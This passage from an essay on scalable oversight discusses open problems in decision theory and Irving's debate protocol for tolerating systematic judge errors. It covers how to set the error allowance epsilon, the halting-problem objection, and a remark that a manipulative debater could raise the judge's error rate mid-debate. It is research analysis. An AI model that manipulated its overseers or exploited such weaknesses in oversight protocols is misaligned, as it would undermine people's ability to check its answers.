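Dai is also pessimistic because the successor he proposed, updateless decision theory, came with open problems of its own. Under this theory, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists the problems. In one, a population contains mostly updateless agents and a few causal ones, and no agent can tell which kind another is. They meet at random to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose 90% are updateless and cooperate because most of the others reason as they do. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0,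 each updateless agent averages 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while a causal agent, who defects, averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

Relativity explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but work on a successor to causal decision theory has so far added more puzzles. An overseer can still add each new puzzle to a list of the kinds of question to leave unanswered. But even a growing list doesn't show where the model's limits are, and Dai is right that nobody knows what else belongs on it.

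Another commenter on the exchange thought that Dai had conflated questions whose true answer takes a lot of work to find with questions that have no true answer, where people can only weigh their intuitions against each other. The commenter put ethics and decision theory in the second group. If that is right, the limit of an ethical theory is just the point where people stop endorsing its results after reflection, and that point may differ from person to person.

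### The cost of declining to answer

Even if an overseer knows exactly where theory A stops, the questions beyond it go unanswered. Buhl and colleagues accept a similar limitation in their debate protocol, which returns no answer when an argument is unstable. This avoids false answers, but they note that the protocol isn't very useful if it leaves a large fraction of the relevant questions unanswered.

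Suppose 30 of a company's questions lie outside A's range, and A would get 18 of them right anyway. The company gains 1 for each right answer and loses 2 for each wrong one. Answering all 30 gains 18 and loses 24, so it is better to decline. But if outsiders bear half the loss from mistakes, the company loses only 12 and comes out 6 ahead, so it will answer if it cares only about its own balance. A cautious rival forgoes the 18 right answers and may also suffer from the other company's mistakes. If the incautious company can use theory B, it gets all 30 right, and its rival gives up even more by declining. Irving's cap is therefore much easier to keep if competitors face the same restriction.

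Some decisions can't wait for a better theory. Harbour officials have to set a catch limit before the season opens, and keeping last year's limit is also a decision. If they learn that the model doesn't settle what the limit should be, they know not to rely on it, but they still have to choose a limit, perhaps the one that would be easiest to reverse.

### The judge's own range

Step 4 of Irving's argument needs a judge who can tell when a theory has gone too far, but judges are reliable only on some questions. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a way to tolerate some of their mistakes in recursive debate, where a person answers only the small questions at the end of the argument. Irving assumes that people are wrong on an unknown set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total. One debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim,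 and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose a set of questions that makes up at most ε of the total, weighted by how common each question is. Whenever the debate reaches a question in Bob's set, he can replace the person's answer with any other.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if some argument for the claim holds up under every set of errors of that size. A false claim that relies on human mistakes fails because Bob can overrule those mistakes.

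Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. Two hundred questions ask whether a group of fishers kept to their agreement on a given day, and the judge answers yes to 140 of them. Alice can still establish that the fishers kept to it on most days, since Bob can only reduce the 140 to 130. She can't establish that they kept to it on all 140 days, even if they did, because Bob needs to overrule only one answer.

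No debater could write out such a set for every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob once the debaters know the claim, and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. Researchers would test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't overrule people too often. The copy would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, which Irving says could be very hard.

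#### Which questions to count

The fraction ε means little unless we know which set of questions it is measured over. Irving contrasts the questions people normally receive with the ones trained debaters end up asking, which could be very strange. Suppose people always misjudge whether a game fits a fishery, but only 0.5% of the questions they normally receive are of this kind. Their overall error rate on normal questions can still be below 1%. In a debate about fishing policy, however, most of the questions may be of this kind, and the judge would then get most of them wrong.

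If Bob's allowance is 1% of ordinary questions, he can overrule everything about the fishery, and Alice can't establish any claim about it. If the allowance is 1% of the questions in the debate, nearly all the judge's mistakes go uncorrected. Researchers can watch trained debaters to learn what they ask, but Irving stresses that people's accuracy on those questions is still an assumption.

In the exchange with Dai, Irving also mentioned looking for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate's questions differ too much from the ones people usually get right. Like the toxicologists' distance check, such a protocol could miss an unusual case that looks ordinary.

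#### Setting the error rate

Dai asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with. Irving suggested two methods. Researchers can sometimes get better answers from larger teams with more expertise and time, then check how often the ordinary judge's answers differ. They can also raise ε until the system stops making progress on the task, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that the second method "isn't amazing", and it sets the safety margin by how much usefulness is lost.

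The first method finds only the mistakes that extra effort corrects. Irving has elsewhere given an example of a mistake that extra effort might not correct. Many organizations plan to use AI systems for safety research, and Irving remarks that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. A larger team might be just as wrong if its members share that optimism. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, added that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. If so, ε isn't a fixed property of the judge, and a manipulative debater could raise it during the debate.

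#### The halting-problem objection

Dai's other objection applies even to a judge who is never wrong. No computer program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Dai imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that always answers this question correctly. Alice and Bob debate whether one program, T, stops, and Bob can overrule the oracle's answers for a fraction ε of all programs. T and the programs relevant to it are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overrule every answer about them. Alice then wins only if she can prove the answer without the oracle.

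Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and he assumed that Bob chooses what to overrule after seeing the question, as Bob does in the version with a saved copy. Irving replied about how to set ε but didn't address this objection. The objection seems serious for ordinary subjects too. Questions about one harbour are a tiny fraction of all the questions people answer, so Bob could overrule everything a local official knows about that harbour.

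Counting only questions about the harbour would stop this, but somebody would then need evidence that the official is rarely wrong about that harbour. Bob could instead choose the set before learning the debate's topic, which would prevent Bob from aiming it at one harbour. But Bob would then have to know in advance where people go wrong on every topic that might come up.
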